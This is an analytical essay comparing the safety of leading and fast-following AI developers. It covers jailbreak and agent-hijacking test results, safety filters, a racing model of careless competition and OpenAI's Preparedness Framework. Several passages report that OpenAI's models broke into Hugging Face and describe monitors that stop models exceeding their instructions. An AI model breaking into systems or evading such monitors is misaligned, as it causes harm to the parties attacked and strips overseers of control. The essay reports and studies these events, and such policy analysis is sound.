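Measuring a safety lag in months makes sense only if the leader keeps improving. The best capability scores do rise fairly steadily, but a new model can be easier to jailbreak than an old one, as Tong and colleagues' tests of two versions of DeepSeek's V3.2 suggest. In a hypothetical case, attacks succeed on 30% of requests against a leader's January model, 15% against its May model and 25% against its September model. A follower releases a model in November that also scores 25%. The follower is two months behind if its model is matched to the September one, but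 six to ten months behind if the lag is counted from when the leader first did that well, sometime between January and May.

The result also depends on which company counts as the leader. In July 2026, FAR.AI found hundreds of broad jailbreaks for Google's and xAI's flagship models but none for OpenAI's or Anthropic's. V4-Pro might have no safety lag behind xAI but a very long one behind Anthropic.

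Filters also make it harder to compare downloadable models with leading American ones. FAR.AI found no broad jailbreak for OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks. OpenAI presents that figure as a measure of the model's trained refusals, whereas FAR.AI tested the whole service, including its filters. A downloadable model that refused 59% of such requests could look level with a leading American model or far behind it, depending on the test.

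CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 comes closest to a fair test, because its safeguard tests included Opus 4.6, the model it rated about equal to GLM-5.2 in hacking. GLM-5.2 did worse than the American models on biology and adaptive hijacking, which fits the claim that fast catch-up outpaces safety work, but it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. Opus had Anthropic's filters on while GLM-5.2 had none, so the comparison can't show whether GLM-5.2's worse results came from weaker training or the lack of a filter.

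To answer this properly, testers would need to run a set of private requests and attacks, fixed in advance, on every major model from both leaders and followers at release. They couldn't do all of this later, because companies withdraw old models and change their filters without announcing it. Each attack, including those that adapt to the model, should get the same budget. Testers would need access to the leaders' models with the filters both on and off. They would also have to count harmless requests that were wrongly refused, or a model could score best by refusing everything.

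With such data, CAISI's method would work for safety too. If attack *k* has strength *a*<sub>k</sub> and model *i* has robustness *r*<sub>i</sub>, then

$$P(\text{attack } k \text{ succeeds on model } i) = \sigma(a_k - r_i)$$

and one could read off the safety lag in months, next to the capability lag. Delays in publishing safety tests are much easier to measure, since they only require two dates. R1's was 240 days, whereas OpenAI published a system card for o1 at release.

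### Why safeguards might spread more slowly

Distillation gives a follower whatever is in the leading model's answers. A follower that asks thousands of mathematics and programming questions gets worked solutions and hardly any refusals, because such questions rarely give a model reason to refuse. Followers evidently still find distillation worthwhile, as OpenAI published a post on 30 September 2026 about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

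Many of a leader's safeguards are separate from its model's answers. OpenAI describes several for Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking ability that the company was preparing to release in September 2026: trained refusals, classifiers that look for misuse, stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and monitors that stop the model if it exceeds its instructions. A follower would have to build its own versions of these.

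OpenAI published deliberative alignment, its method for training refusals, so safety methods can spread too. But OpenAI published it only one month before DeepSeek released R1, and fast followers still have to choose to use such methods.

It's not clear that customers give followers much reason to work on safety. Hall cites a Mozilla report that found seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. These models are cheap. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. After FAR.AI reported on V4-Pro's jailbreaks, DeepSeek's next model still became the most popular on OpenRouter for a week. Z.ai reported coding scores for GLM-5.2 but, according to CAISI, none for safeguards or resistance to hijacking, even though GLM-5.2 would have done well on some of those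 tests.

Some customers want fewer refusals. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study cyber defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open models are an alternative for them, as they were for Hugging Face.

Customers should care more about agent hijacking than about jailbreaks, because hijacking can expose their own passwords, while the victim of a crime committed with a jailbroken model is usually a stranger. This suggests that followers will improve faster on hijacking than on jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried, which is consistent with this prediction, but it is only one model.

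### What racing theory predicts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI then causes a disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins without one. The number *e*, called enmity, represents how much a team minds losing.

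The case of two teams that know each other's capability is easy to solve. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and would then score about *s* − Δ on average. If it lets the leader win, it scores (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays if

$$s - \Delta > (1-e)s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead, Δ, is greater than *e*. With *e* = 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, it chooses 0.5. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, it chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. The follower stays just close enough to threaten the leader, with a safety level of 0.1 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. So the model predicts that followers are less careful than leaders, and that both become less careful as the race gets closer.

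Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can knowing more about every team's capabilities, and public leaderboards provide much of that knowledge.

The race model has a single finish line and assumes that safety work always slows developers down. But companies release a new AI model every few months, and some safeguards are quick to add. More safety training would have taken DeepSeek very little computing time, so the need for speed doesn't fully explain why R1 had so little. The race model applies better to measures that take months, such as thorough testing or a pause in training. It also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, which are closer to each other in the race than to any Chinese developer, had the most jailbreak-resistant models in FAR.AI's tests.

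### Evidence against a general rule

Weak safeguards do not seem to be an unavoidable result of catching up quickly. It took researchers little effort to teach R1's distilled versions to refuse direct harmful requests, and by 2026 V4-Pro refused all of the direct requests that FAR.AI sent.

The comparison between V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 is also evidence against the claim. If fast catch-up displaced safety work, the faster follower should have had weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2 had the shorter lag in CAISI's overall estimate and in both of AISI's hacking tests, but it was harder to jailbreak than V4-Pro. Two models are too few to settle the question, but the comparison suggests that a developer's priorities matter more than its speed.

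Not all the leading Western models of R1's time were well protected either. Cisco's attack had also worked on most behaviours for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. Llama is weak evidence, since Meta was also trying to catch up with OpenAI, but GPT-4o was the leading company's main model. R1 looked so bad next to o1 partly because OpenAI had just greatly improved its own safeguards.

None of this rules out the weaker claim that followers tend to lag further on jailbreak resistance and published tests than on capability, but can close the gap if they try.

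### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Fast followers could also reduce safety by changing what the leaders do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of 15 April 2025, has a section for this. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases any model with "High" ability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. For "Critical" ability, it requires them during development as well. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may adjust its own requirements in that area. It sets three conditions:

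- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and shares information to support that.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety reviews.

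The clause has a sensible argument behind it. If anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, strict refusals by OpenAI's equally capable model prevent less harm but still hinder legitimate users. But open weights make two of the conditions easy to meet. Users can remove all the safeguards from a downloaded model, so almost any safeguard OpenAI kept would be more protective. And once a dangerous ability is freely available, one more source of it adds little to the overall risk. Public acknowledgement is probably the strongest of the three conditions, because outsiders can see whether it happens.

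Under another part of the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, including rivals' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. A careless rival could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

### Has OpenAI used it?

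OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it again promised to acknowledge any adjustment, and its main safety announcements in August and September 2026 contain no such acknowledgement.

OpenAI may have had the opportunity. It first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from that month. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 from June, and its safeguards did little to stop AISI's tests. If GPT-5.3-Codex was the model OpenAI treated as High, a rival had arguably released a High system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would still have had to confirm that by its own standards.

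Instead, OpenAI tightened its safeguards that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release next, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI also introduced new monitoring during training and testing, which uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstates this as "a fifth of the machine", since the figure doesn't cover all of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI then delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the company's hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

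OpenAI did all this because its models had broken into Hugging Face and because Astra might be its first Critical model, not in response to a follower. This shows that a leader can become more careful while followers are getting closer. Competition may still have affected how careful OpenAI was before the break-in, when it wasn't monitoring the models involved. In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

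OpenAI is now rewriting the framework and hasn't announced whether the clause will stay. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The next month, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for the leading labs to act collectively, and for governments to change incentives so that safety keeps pace with capability.

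The capability lag limits how cautious a leading developer can be on its own without losing its lead. If the best open model is four months behind in hacking, a two-week pause would use up just over a tenth of the lead, and a four-month pause would use up all of it. AISI points out that defenders also need those months to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.
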